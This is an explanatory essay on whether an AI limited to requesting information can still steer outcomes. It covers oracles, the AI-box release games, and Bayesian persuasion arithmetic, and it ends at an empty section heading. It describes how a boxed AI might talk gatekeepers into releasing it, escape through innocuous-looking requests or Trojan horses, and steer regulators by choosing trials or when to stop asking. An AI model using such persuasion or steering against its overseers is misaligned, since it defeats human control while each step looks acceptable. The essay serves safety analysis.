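# Can an AI that may only ask humans for information still control what happens?

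## What is an information-request channel, and why might it seem safe?

An information-request channel, or request channel, is an arrangement in which an AI can affect the world only by asking people for information and reporting on what they supply. The AI has no robot arm, bank account or internet connection. People have to take any measurements it needs, decide whether to act on the results, and carry out any action themselves.

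A request channel is a kind of box, which in AI safety research means any arrangement that cuts an AI off from the world except for a controlled line of communication. Researchers are interested in boxes because engineers may learn to build systems far more capable than people before anyone learns to give such systems safe goals. A box might let people use such a system's intelligence without having to trust it.

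### The oracle proposal

The best-known boxed system is the oracle, an AI that only answers the questions people put to it. According to *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) saw no strong reason for AI to stop at human level, and a system well above that level would have great power to direct the future by goals that might be flawed. Because solving this problem in general had proved harder than expected, they considered a more limited solution, a system that acts only by answering questions. They examined physical isolation, ways to measure an oracle's accuracy, the difficulty of programming a system to do nothing but answer, and the psychological weaknesses of the people who read the answers. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an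 unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a variant of the text, raises the central question of whether an oracle is dangerous in itself, apart from owners who could put it to selfish or destructive use: oracles "do not themselves pose a risk. Or do they?"

The doubt arises because people act on answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper on how to build advanced AI without goals of its own, acknowledges that even a question-answering oracle can count as an agent that affects the world indirectly through its users' decisions. A request channel has the same weakness, since there too the system can influence events only through the text a person reads.

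An oracle answers questions that people choose, using whatever information it already has, whereas a system with a request channel starts the exchange itself and chooses what to find out next, from whom and in what order. This gives the system more freedom than it might seem to have. If people ask an oracle whether a drug works, it gives an answer. A request-channel system may instead propose a twelve-week trial in patients over sixty, and someone then has to decide whether to run it.

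A tool, such as a statistics package, does what its operator sets it to do and proposes nothing. An agent with its own means of acting could book the clinic and dose the patients itself. Laboratory AI already spans much of the range between the two. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey, describes ChemAgents, which physically carried out six multistep chemistry tasks and then a seventh in a new laboratory, as well as BioDiscoveryAgent and CRISPR-GPT, which design gene experiments and leave the bench work to others. The survey treats proposing an experiment, executing it and confirming the result as separate responsibilities. With a request channel, the system does the proposing and reporting, and people carry out the experiments and confirm the results.

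The line between an oracle and an agent may be less sharp than these definitions suggest. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) puts both on one scale, based on how much of a person's behaviour follows the system's advice. The scale runs from zero, where the system is a boxed oracle, to one, where it is an agent that acts through the person without any new equipment.

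### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to approve a new drug and has a very capable system to help. The system may only request trials, measurements and records, and report what they show. It might first request a trial with 400 patients, half of them on a placebo. A reviewer (any person who decides whether to fulfil a request or accept a result) approves, refuses or changes the request. Doctors and nurses then run the trial and send the figures to the system, which analyses them and writes a report. The regulator approves the drug, turns it down, or lets the system make another request, which starts the cycle again.

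Something close to this already happens in drug research. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, described a group of cooperating AI agents, also called Robin, that the research organisation FutureHouse set to work on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten disease mechanisms, chose a test of how well retinal cells swallow debris, and suggested 30 existing drugs to try in it. The researchers tested the top five in the laboratory. Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensing cells as the debris, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. After seeing the results, Robin asked for a follow-up experiment on gene activity and proposed more drugs, of which the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma medicine. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Demonstrating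 end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that people carried out the physical experiments, while "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven."

Robin only partly resembles an information-request channel, because nobody built it as a safety measure and it searched the literature without asking anyone. The closest published safety design is the "Scientist AI" proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. That system would consider many competing theories, assign each a probability, and propose experiments likely to tell them apart. People would perform or simulate the experiments and give it the data. A guardrail would estimate each proposal's chance of harm and screen out the dangerous ones.

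The design's proponents break agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means to act on the world), and they want to remove the goals as well as reduce the affordances. A request channel by itself only reduces the affordances, so the system keeps whatever goals it had.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same programme, separates the part of the system that acts from the part that has to stay honest. The predictor only estimates probabilities, while people or openly written, audited code gather the information. This answers a possible objection that running experiments and asking targeted questions is what agents do, so a system without goals could never do it well. The answer is reasonable about which part of the system has the goals, but it depends heavily on whoever writes and audits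 the code, and the paper puts the design of an agent built on the predictor outside its scope.

### Priors, posteriors and bits

Before any trial, the regulator in the example thinks there is a 30% chance that the drug works. This is the regulator's prior, the probability they give a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. The probability they give it after seeing the evidence is the posterior. The regulator approves the drug if the posterior is at least 50%.

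Say the trial comes out positive 80% of the time for a drug that works and 20% of the time for one that does not. Picture 1,000 drugs like this one. Of the 300 that work, 240 get a positive result, and so do 140 of the 700 that don't. That makes 380 positive results, 240 of them for drugs that work, so after a positive trial the posterior is 240/380, or about 63%, and the regulator approves. A negative trial leaves 60 working drugs among 620, a posterior just under 10%. The general rule, Bayes' theorem, is

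P(works | result) = P(works) × P(result | works) / P(result),

where the bar means "given". A prior of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, and approval needs even odds. The regulator will therefore approve after any result that is at least 7/3 times (roughly 2.3 times) as likely for a working drug as for a useless one. The positive result above is four times as likely.

Information is usually measured in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, two bits settle a choice among four, and ten bits a choice among 1,024. The two answers to the regulator's question are not equally likely (30% and 70%), so a complete answer provides slightly less than one bit, about 0.88. The trial just described provides about 0.24 of a bit on average. A better trial, with 90% in place of 80% and 10% in place of 20%, would provide about 0.46. The Scientist AI would look for "informative" experiments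 in this sense, favouring those with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty.

The number of bits in an answer measures how much a person learns from it, but not how much depends on it. The regulator's verdict is a yes or no, so it takes only one bit, however large its consequences. This matters for any plan to make an oracle safe by limiting how much it may output.

### Requests that change the world

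Some requests are for data that already exist. The drug system might ask for hospital records of patients who took a similar medicine, and somebody would look them up. A planned assistant at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, would also use existing data. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a pilot in which the assistant can query telemetry, alarm histories and documentation directly, without a reviewer for each query, but cannot execute any control action. Reading an old alarm log does not change the detector. Requests for existing data mostly leave the world as it was, though they can have small side effects. For example, a clerk who has to pull a set of files learns what somebody is interested in.

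Other requests are for data that doesn't exist yet, and to produce it people have to do something they would not otherwise have done. In a trial of 400 patients, for example, 200 take a new drug for twelve weeks. Their doctors get used to prescribing it. Some of the patients feel better, whether or not the drug is the reason, and would be sorry to lose it.

The same thing happens with innocent requests. Suppose a system asks what bread costs in a town, and surveyors ring every bakery once a week to find out. The bakers now know that someone is comparing prices. Some may cut theirs, and others may learn that they charge less than their competitors and raise their prices. Or suppose a system asks whether free bus passes would get people out of their cars, and a city gives passes to 5,000 residents for six months to find out. The city gets its figures, but those 5,000 residents now have a reason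 to vote for free bus passes. Nobody lied in either case, and a reviewer would have had no obvious reason to refuse either request.

The oracle literature discusses a related problem called performative prediction, in which a forecast changes what it forecasts. For example, a warning of a bank run can start one. Bengio and colleagues handle this by having their predictor treat the release of a forecast as an event with consequences. But a forecast has no effect until someone reads it, whereas a trial or a pilot scheme has effects while people are still collecting the data, before the system reports anything. Those effects remain even if the regulator later discards the report.

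A system could prefer some of these requests to others without caring about bread or buses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions, and might do this by making the world more predictable. Such an AI would have a reason to request pilot schemes that make hospitals or shops behave more alike. The paper also warns that an AI that designs experiments might tamper with its sources of information, and proposes to exclude such hacking from the experiment's scope. That rule seems sensible against a system that interferes with its own code or measuring instruments. It is less clear how the rule would catch the bus passes, because the side effect in that case is the pilot itself.

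### The argument for safety

The case for the request channel can look very strong. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. The system can act only through its requests and its reports.
2. People are free to refuse any request and to ignore any report.
3. People can judge each request and each result.
4. If every request in a series is acceptable, the series as a whole is acceptable.
5. So outcomes stay in human hands.

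The argument is attractive partly because none of its premises are about the system's goals. If the premises hold, those goals should not matter much.

The conclusion can be read in two ways, though. The weaker reading is that a person signs every decision, which a request channel guarantees almost by definition. The stronger reading is that people also get roughly the outcomes they would have chosen with full information. The stronger reading fails if the system steers, which means moving an outcome towards what the system favours and away from what people would have chosen with full information. A regulator can be steered even while signing every page. The argument is interesting only if it supports the stronger reading, and different ways of steering challenge different premises.

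Premise 1, that the system acts only through requests and reports, resembles claims already used in engineering. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists standard claims for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. One is the "actuation-limited" claim, such as "System X cannot issue direct actuation commands to industrial equipment." The paper also distinguishes limits that designers impose, such as a disabled network connection, from limits that assume the system is unable or unwilling to do something. A request channel needs limits that designers impose. If the system had another way to affect the outside world, premise 1 would be false. Requests for new data don't make the premise false, but they make it much less reassuring, because fulfilling them can involve a great deal of activity by other people.

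Persuasion targets premise 2, the freedom to refuse. In the AI-box experiments, a person playing a boxed AI tried to talk another person into letting it out, using only text. Habit may weaken the same freedom less noticeably. Oberman points out that the freedom to ignore advice is a property of a single exchange, whereas safety has to last through a whole relationship. His example is a driver who starts by checking an assistant's directions, finds them usually right, stops checking, and a year later could not reconstruct the route alone, despite having been free to ignore the directions all along. The teams behind Robin and a similar system, Co-Scientist, both stress that a scientist would always be in the loop, Nature Asia reported in 2026. That ensures someone has the power to refuse, but it doesn't establish how often they would use it.

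Premise 3, that people can judge each request and result, is harder to meet when wording makes the same facts look better or worse, when the system writes faster than reviewers can read, or when the material is difficult. Robin gives a small example of difficulty. The system's analysis found that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake 7.5-fold, while the human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. There is no sign that the system was steering anyone. Ghareeb and colleagues explain that this kind of analysis involves judgement calls on which human scientists also differ, and that the system's own results can vary between runs on identical data. Both analyses agreed that the drug had an effect, but a reviewer with only the system's report would have had no particular reason to doubt the 7.5-fold figure.

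Premise 4, about the series as a whole, is the easiest to overlook because reviewers usually see requests one at a time. Suppose the drug system asks for a trial in younger patients, then for a measurement that tends to improve early, and then says it has enough. Each request is reasonable and each result is true, but a different set of equally reasonable requests might have left the regulator below 50%. The choice of whom to ask can have a similar effect when the system is supposed to learn its goals from people. If patients and insurers want different things from a drug, a system that is allowed to choose which group to survey first has some influence over which goals it ends up with, even though a reviewer would have no reason to object to either survey.

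## What did the AI-box experiments test, and what did they show?

The argument for the request channel depends on the assumption that people stay free to refuse. The AI-box experiments, a series of role-playing games that began in 2002, tested that assumption. In a private text chat, one person plays an AI in a box and another plays the gatekeeper, who can release the AI but tries not to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, devised the game to settle an argument he kept having. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote out the argument as a dialogue in *AI-Box Experiments*. One speaker wants to seal the AI in hardware with a single communication line to its programmers. The other answers that an AI much smarter than people would persuade the programmers to let it out. The first speaker can't imagine anything the AI could say to persuade them,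 and points out that a person can always say no. The second speaker offers to play the AI, with the first as gatekeeper. They will talk for at least two hours, and if the AI is still in the box at the end, the gatekeeper gets $10.

Yudkowsky played the AI twice that year, against Nathan Russell in March for $10 and against David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out of the box.

### The rules

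Yudkowsky wrote the rules down after the second game. The first two games required only secrecy and the two-hour minimum, although he reported following the rules for the AI player in both.

The AI player may not offer or threaten anything outside the story, so promising the gatekeeper $100 after the game or sending real thugs after them breaks the rules. The release also has to be voluntary, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in reply to some other question does not count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but can resist however they like, including by being illogical or dropping out of character. Tuxedage, a LessWrong member who reported on later games in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, objected that a gatekeeper could just type "k" after every message, and wrote a stricter version of the rules that forbids this.

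One unusual rule lets the AI player decide what is true within the scenario. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can claim to provide one, and both players then treat it as real. If the gatekeeper tests the cure or inspects the AI's source code, the AI player supplies the result. Yudkowsky's reason was that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its own code and fake the appearance of its thoughts. The gatekeeper can still accept that the cure works and refuse to release the AI.

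Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. When a member of the mailing list asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky refused because he expected people to read them and decide that they wouldn't have been convinced. He also joked that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password". A root password gives full control of a computer.

### The record

In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky described three more games, which he played because people began offering him thousands of dollars and the money tempted him. These opponents were curious, but they didn't seem sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them. He won the first game and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

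Other people have since reported games, and the most detailed accounts are by Tuxedage, pinkgothic (*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, 2015) and Datawitch (*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*). The games they describe, together with Yudkowsky's five, make twelve.

| When | AI player | Gatekeeper | Money riding on the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | Released |
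| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | Released |
| Later | Yudkowsky | Three opponents | Thousands of dollars | One release, two refusals |
| Early 2013 | Tuxedage | Leotal | None reported | Refused |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | None reported | AI player conceded |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $40 | Released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $750 | Refused |
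| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $750 | Refused |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | None | Released |
| About 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | None | Released |

The AI got out in six of the twelve games, but this is not a reliable estimate of its success rate. Tuxedage wrote in 2013 that people had played a great many games and that a win for the AI was "definitely the exception rather than the norm". At least two commenters on Datawitch's report mentioned having won as gatekeepers, and one of them wondered how many people never bother to report a predictable win. However, a commenter on Tuxedage's report recalled a series of games with people from outside the LessWrong community in which everyone but one devout Christian let the AI out, but called this memory "extremely fallible".

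*AI Box Experiment Update #3* describes two games that Tuxedage lost as the AI player, for a fee of $300 each and a further $750 if the AI got out. In the game against Alexei, the players changed the rules so that the gatekeeper, rather than the AI player, decided what was true in the story. Tuxedage lost after two and a half hours and declined to blame the rule change. The second game lasted five hours and ran to 17,000 words. That gatekeeper had prepared by studying Tuxedage's earlier reports, and thought there was a large chance of giving in without them. If that's right, the secrecy rule makes the AI player's job easier, and real gatekeepers with past conversations to study might do better than the record suggests.

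The players were also bad at predicting their own games. Tuxedage put his chances of winning these two at 90% and 85%. The gatekeepers' estimates of 2% and under 1% were closer. But in pinkgothic's game, the gatekeeper gave the AI a 0% chance and pinkgothic, playing the AI, fully expected to lose, yet the AI got out.

The pinkgothic game is unusual because the players published their log, with one stretch reconstructed from memory after the gatekeeper's computer restarted. They had agreed that the AI would lose if it had not been released within two and a half hours, but the gatekeeper forgot to look at the clock and released it after two hours and 32 minutes. An outside reviewer accepted the result as a win but had a reservation about the players' agreed story, in which the gatekeeper headed the project and had employed competent people to build the AI. That may have encouraged the gatekeeper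 to trust it.

### How much the games prove

One committed person opening the box is enough to refute the claim that no conversation could ever get such a person to open it. Yudkowsky argues that people who can't think of a convincing argument have only failed to find one so far, which doesn't show that none exists. Alexei came to the same view after winning, and called the failure to imagine a persuasive argument "a terrible method" of estimating one's chance of being persuaded.

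A doubter can still say that the last gatekeeper was weak and that they would have held out. Yudkowsky's second opponent made nearly the same objection. He remembered that the first had let the AI out, said it proved nothing, and then lost his own game. Yudkowsky meant the secrecy rule to make such claims harder to believe.

Secrecy, however, prevents outsiders from checking what happened. One commenter on Datawitch's report suggested that the AI player might have bribed the gatekeeper to pretend, or that the gatekeeper might have wanted to spread the belief that boxed AIs can escape. Yudkowsky denied having bribed anyone, and Tuxedage had an earlier opponent read the log of the SoundLogic game to confirm that it followed the rules. Another commenter proposed that a trusted third party could read each log and report only whether a few such suspicions were true. In 2002, a reader, Hal Finney,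 had suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how firm the gatekeeper's resolve was. Yudkowsky liked the idea and promised to suggest it next time.

The choice of players also limits the evidence. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and who said they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them. Games against such people test whether they could be persuaded, but are poor evidence of how often a trained guard or an ordinary official would give in.

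A human played the AI, which in one respect strengthens the result, since a more capable system could type anything that Yudkowsky typed. But the gatekeeper also knows that no dangerous machine exists, so letting it out harms nobody. Datawitch answered that the game is easier for the gatekeeper in other ways, because it takes a few hours, whereas guarding a real AI would be a full-time job. Both points seem right, and nobody knows which matters more.

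The size of the bets might show how much the lack of real consequences matters. Yudkowsky won both games with small bets but only one of the three with large bets. That fits the idea that gatekeepers hold out when losing hurts, but five games can't establish it. If his three wins were spread at random over the five games, they would include both small-bet games 30% of the time. A large bet also distorts the role-play, because it gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even when the AI has made a good case within the story. A real guard would have something to lose by opening the box, but might also have something to gain, such as a cure the AI offers for a sick child.

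Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems fair. They are a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to be immune to persuasion, but they are almost no help in estimating how often persuasion would work.

A controlled version would help, and language models make one fairly cheap to run, but no published experiment seems to have a language model play the AI against human gatekeepers. The closest is a set of war games in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), where models play both the escaping AI and its monitor. Each side submits five actions per simulated month, and a narrator combines them into a story. After five months, the narrator rules on whether the AI has escaped. The games test planning against another model rather than persuasion of people, and the paper acknowledges that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.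 On persuasion, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that models beat paid human persuaders, although people complied less over repeated interactions.

### Release and steering

The rule most relevant to a request channel is that the AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let it go. The AI doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device, or grants "input-only access" to the internet that lets the AI send any HTTP GET command. Yudkowsky described these as things a real AI "could obviously use to get loose".

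An HTTP GET command asks a web server for a page. The request also carries text out to the server, whose operator can read the address the AI asked for. This is close to a request channel, with web servers in place of people. So the game's inventor took it as obvious that an AI might escape by asking for information. He set the matter aside because he was testing a different claim, that an AI could take over a person's mind through a text terminal.

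The exclusion makes sense for that purpose, but it lets a gatekeeper give away a great deal and still count as the winner. In one reported game, the AI player lost and complained that the gatekeeper was like a bureaucracy. By then, within the story, the AI had obtained the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and live video from people's phones, and had gotten nanobots released into the atmosphere.

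A gatekeeper also has a much simpler job than a reviewer. Gatekeepers know the one thing they must not do, and they lose nothing by refusing. The regulator from the drug example can't refuse every request, because most will be reasonable and refusing them all would mean never finding out whether the drug works. There may also be no moment that calls for special resistance, because a system that steers doesn't need to plead for its freedom, which would alert a gatekeeper.

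The difference also makes the games weaker evidence against request channels. Yudkowsky and the other AI players could argue about anything for hours. A strict request channel, which carries only requests and results, would leave much less room for argument. Even if every reported win for the AI was real, the same thing might not happen through such a narrow channel.

### Committees and Trojan horses

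Yudkowsky suggested several variants for other people to try. In one, the AI player has to convince all or most of a committee of gatekeepers. In another, a single gatekeeper imagines the committee, which is easier to organise but mostly tests whether thinking through other people's objections helps one person to resist. In a third, the gatekeeper is physically able to free the AI but has no right to, like a night janitor with a phone, so the experiment would test loyalty to the rules as much as judgement about the AI.

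In the most interesting committee, any member is able to free the AI alone, but the rules allow it only by joint decision. The AI can talk to any member in secret, and members can report those conversations to the others, truthfully or not. This would test whether the AI can find the weakest member and whether the others would notice in time.

The chance of release depends heavily on how many gatekeepers must agree to it. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI has a 30% chance of persuading any one gatekeeper, and that three gatekeepers decide independently. If all three must agree, the chance of release is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. If a majority is enough, it is about 22%. If any one of them can open the box, it is about 66%, more than twice the risk with a single gatekeeper. Real committee members would hear similar arguments and influence each other, so requiring unanimity would probably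 be less safe than the 3% figure suggests.

Prisons give some reason to hope that an AI can be contained. In Byzantine Laser's forum thread *The AI Box Experiment*, a contributor called Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's observation that prisoners often argue for release, but very few get out that way. A prison has checks and penalties, and a prisoner who persuades one guard still has to get past the next. Byzantine Laser suggested doing the same for AI by giving control of its computers and outside connections to people who have little or no contact with it. That looks like a good defence against a plea for release, but Arenamontanus pointed out that people can also free an AI by running a program for it or following innocent-looking advice, and the people guarding it might see nothing wrong with either.

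Yudkowsky's last variant comes closest to this problem. In it, the AI can also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a Trojan horse, a gift with a hidden means of escape. A third person reads the chat and decides whether that has happened. The blueprint and the internet access could then count as wins. But the judge would need to spot a danger in the design that the gatekeeper had missed, which might be hard if the AI player hides it well. Even a judge who spotted every escape route would have no reason to object to the free bus passes, because a city's pilot scheme doesn't help the AI escape.

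A game about steering would need different scoring, because a gatekeeper could keep the AI in its box for the full two hours and still be steered. The AI player could secretly prefer one verdict in a case that the gatekeeper has to decide, and the organisers could compare the gatekeepers' verdicts with those of similar people who saw all the evidence.

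## Can a system steer a decision by choosing which evidence to ask for?

A system that never lies and never argues can still steer a decision by choosing which investigation people carry out. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. One party picks an investigation and reports the result truthfully. A rational decision-maker, who knows how the investigation works and why the other party picked it, then acts on the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate the idea with a prosecutor and a judge in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011).

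### The prosecutor and the judge

The prosecutor and the judge both start out believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if the evidence leaves the probability of guilt at 50% or more. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, but the law requires the prosecutor to report all the results honestly.

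With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always gives the result "guilty" for a guilty defendant and also gives it for 3/7 of innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones test guilty, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. After a "guilty" result, Bayes' theorem gives

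P(guilty | "guilty") = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%,

which is just enough to convict. The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent, and the judge acquits them. So the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty, and while knowing that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge is right 70% of the time, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. A judge who skipped the investigation and acquitted everyone would also be right 70% of the time. The investigation didn't make the judge more accurate, but it led the judge to send 30 innocent people to prison instead of letting 30 guilty people go free.

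The prosecutor can go no higher than 3/7, because if one more innocent defendant tested guilty, the posterior would fall below 50% and the judge would convict nobody. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, quite generally, a decision-maker who does what the persuader least wants is certain that it is right, while one who does what the persuader wants is usually indifferent between that and another option.

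### A trial that never misses a working drug

The regulator in the drug example has the same prior and threshold as the judge, so the same numbers apply. Suppose the system favours approval whether or not the drug works. It requests a trial that comes out positive for every working drug and for 3/7 of useless ones. The table compares this trial with the two described earlier, for 1,000 drugs of which 300 work.

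| Trial | Positive if the drug works | Positive if it doesn't | Drugs approved | Correct verdicts | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 700 | 0 bits |
| Ordinary | 80% | 20% | 380 | 800 | 0.24 bits |
| Better | 90% | 10% | 340 | 900 | 0.46 bits |
| Chosen to get approval | 100% | 43% | 600 | 700 | 0.28 bits |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 300 | 1,000 | 0.88 bits |

The trial chosen to get approval provides slightly more information than the ordinary trial, yet it leads to 100 fewer correct verdicts. Most of what it adds is certainty about drugs that the regulator would have rejected anyway. A reviewer who ranked requests by the bits of information they are expected to provide would choose it over the ordinary trial. Ranking requests by correct verdicts would avoid this mistake, but the reviewer would need each trial's error rates and may have to ask the system for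 them.

A trial like this would not be hard to build. A useless drug beats a placebo by a tiny amount about half the time, through luck. If the system asks for a large trial and counts it as positive whenever the treated patients do very slightly better, nearly all working drugs will pass and so will a little under half of the useless ones. This works only if the regulator can't see how much better the treated patients did, since that would let them tell a strong result from a lucky one. So the system would have a reason to ask the doctors only which group did better. It could honestly describe the request as a simple trial that almost never misses a working drug.

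In *Bayesian Persuasion?*, a question posted on LessWrong, the economist Tadepalli (2022) asked whether the theory about prosecutors could help people learn from an AI that might manipulate them. In one reply, Eric Neyman doubted that the theory fits, because people choose an AI's reward and could penalise it heavily for withholding anything. Neyman thought the harder problem was getting the AI to tell the truth, which the theory takes for granted.

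This objection is good for an oracle that already knows the answer, but weaker for a request channel, where the system doesn't know whether the drug works and so has no answer to withhold. Its designers would have to penalise it for failing to ask the best question, and they could do that only if they knew what the best question was.

### Deciding when to stop

A system may be able to get the same result without designing a clever trial. Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, studied a person whose only power is to decide whether to gather another piece of public evidence or stop. Their examples include a committee chair who can prolong a discussion or call a vote, and a newspaper that can keep its reporters in a country or bring them home. Everyone sees each piece of evidence at the same time, so nobody has private information.

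In the drug example, the system would request one small test after another, and the regulator would see every result. Once the regulator's belief reaches 50%, the system reports that it has enough evidence. If the belief falls, the system asks for more tests, and it gives up only when the drug is almost certainly useless.

The chance that this succeeds follows from a short calculation. Let the belief start at p, and let the system stop when it reaches either a lower level a or an upper level b. Call the chance of reaching b first q. A rational person can't expect new evidence to raise their belief on average, because if they did, they should have raised it already. So the final beliefs, weighted by how likely they are, must average out to the starting belief:

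q × b + (1 − q) × a = p, which gives q = (p − a) / (b − a).

A system that stops only at approval or at certain failure has b = 0.5 and a = 0. Its chance of approval is 0.3/0.5, or 60%, the same as with the cleverly designed trial. Brocas and Carrillo derive the formula from the individual test results, a longer method that also gives the chance that a useless drug is approved. With these numbers, that chance is again 3/7.

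As long as the tests are small, their accuracy affects how soon a decision is reached but not these chances. A more accurate test is more likely to move the belief in the right direction, but its occasional errors also move the belief further in the wrong one, and the two effects cancel out.

The model's assumptions are generous. Tests are free, instant and unlimited, the system knows the regulator's threshold, and each test moves the regulator's belief by only a small step, so the system can stop exactly at 50%. Larger steps overshoot the threshold. One positive result from the ordinary trial takes the belief from 30% to 63%, so repeating that trial until the regulator approves or gives up succeeds only 0.3/0.63, or about 47%, of the time. Tests that are right 60% of the time raise the success rate to 51%, and tests that are right 51% of the time raise it to 59%. But a working drug would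 need about 1,100 of the 51%-accurate tests on average to win approval. Real trials cost money and take months, so a system would rarely get close to the full 60%.

Brocas and Carrillo also include a middle option, which affects when the system stops asking for evidence. Suppose the regulator grants a restricted approval when its belief that the drug works is between 20% and 50%, and refuses below 20%. If the system values a restricted approval at less than 40% of a full one, it keeps asking for evidence below 20%, as before. If it values a restricted approval more than that, it stops as soon as the belief falls to 20%. The chance of full approval is then (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.5 − 0.2), or one in three, and otherwise the system gets the restricted approval. The regulator therefore never refuses the drug, even though there is a 70% chance that it is useless.

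The regulator can't learn anything about the drug from the system's decision to stop asking, because the system has seen only what the regulator has seen. Nor does the regulator ever gain, in this model, by refusing to look at evidence. The method is hard to object to because each request is reasonable and it isn't suspicious to stop asking once a question seems settled.

### The limit on honest steering

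The main reply to all this comes from the same arithmetic. A rational regulator's posteriors must average to the prior of 30%. Every approval needs a posterior of at least 50%, and no posterior can be below zero, so

0.5 × P(approval) ≤ 0.3, and P(approval) ≤ prior / threshold = 60%.

The limit holds for any number of trials, any stopping rule, and a system of any intelligence. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader facing a rational decision-maker could do no better by communicating in any other way, including lying. This is a serious reason to doubt that a very capable system could get whatever it wants by asking for information.

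The limit is still twice the 30% that full information would give, which leaves plenty of room for steering. A higher threshold leaves less. If the regulator demanded 90% confidence, the system could get approval at most a third of the time, and the regulator would be right about 967 of the 1,000 drugs. That rule is hard to stick to, because a regulator who really thinks 50% is the right bar will sometimes face a drug at 70% and want to approve it. In theory, a decision-maker could force full disclosure by vowing to reject everything short of certainty, but real trials never give certainty, so a regulator who kept the vow would reject every drug.

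Independent evidence looks more practical. Brocas and Carrillo let the decision-maker pay to learn the truth. If this costs a tenth of what a right verdict is worth, the regulator will pay for the check unless they are already at least 90% sure of their verdict. To avoid the check, the system has to raise the regulator's confidence in approval to 90%, and its chance of approval falls to 0.3/0.9, or 33%. The regulator never has to run the check, because having the option is enough to limit the system's influence. If the check were free, the system would have no influence. This only works if the regulator has a way of finding out the truth that doesn't depend on the system.

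A finer choice of verdicts would also make steering harder, because steering depends on a threshold where a small change in belief flips the decision. Suppose the regulator released the drug to a share of patients equal to the probability that it works. The regulator's belief averages 30% under any honest investigation, so the system would expect 30% of patients to get the drug whatever evidence it requested. Brocas and Carrillo make the same point about a hiring committee whose chance of voting for a candidate rises linearly with the candidate's quality. Releasing a drug this way would be odd, though, since some patients would get a medicine that the regulator thinks probably doesn't work.

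The limit applies to a single reviewer, and a panel can be easier to steer. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, give an example with three voters and a proposal worth 1.1 to one voter and −1 to each of the other two. Nobody knows who the winner is, so each voter expects to lose 0.3 and all three would reject the proposal. If they learned who the winner was, the two losers would still reject it. But a politician can order an experiment that reveals only one of the losers. Each of the other two voters then has an even chance of being the winner and expects to gain 0.05, so the proposal passes by two votes to one. It passes every time, even though it leaves every voter worse off on average. Requiring unanimity would block it, because the exposed loser would always vote no.

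The calculation also assumes that the system knows no more about the drug than the regulator does, which is unlikely for a very capable system. In *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, Jiang (2024) considers a drug company that has learned something from animal tests and then pays for a public trial. If good news is not much costlier to produce than bad news, a confident company picks a more demanding trial than a doubtful one would, so the regulator can learn something from the choice of trial. If good news is much costlier, companies that know different things may pick the same trial, and the regulator can learn less than if the company had learned nothing from the animal tests. To learn from the choice, the regulator has to know what the other side wants, which is easy to guess for a drug company but perhaps not for an AI.

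In another reply to Tadepalli, Charlie Steiner raised the more basic doubt that an AI might get the judge to do something other than Bayesian updating. If people misread evidence, or if the wording of a report sways them, approvals can go above 60%.

### Requests that the reviewer never sees

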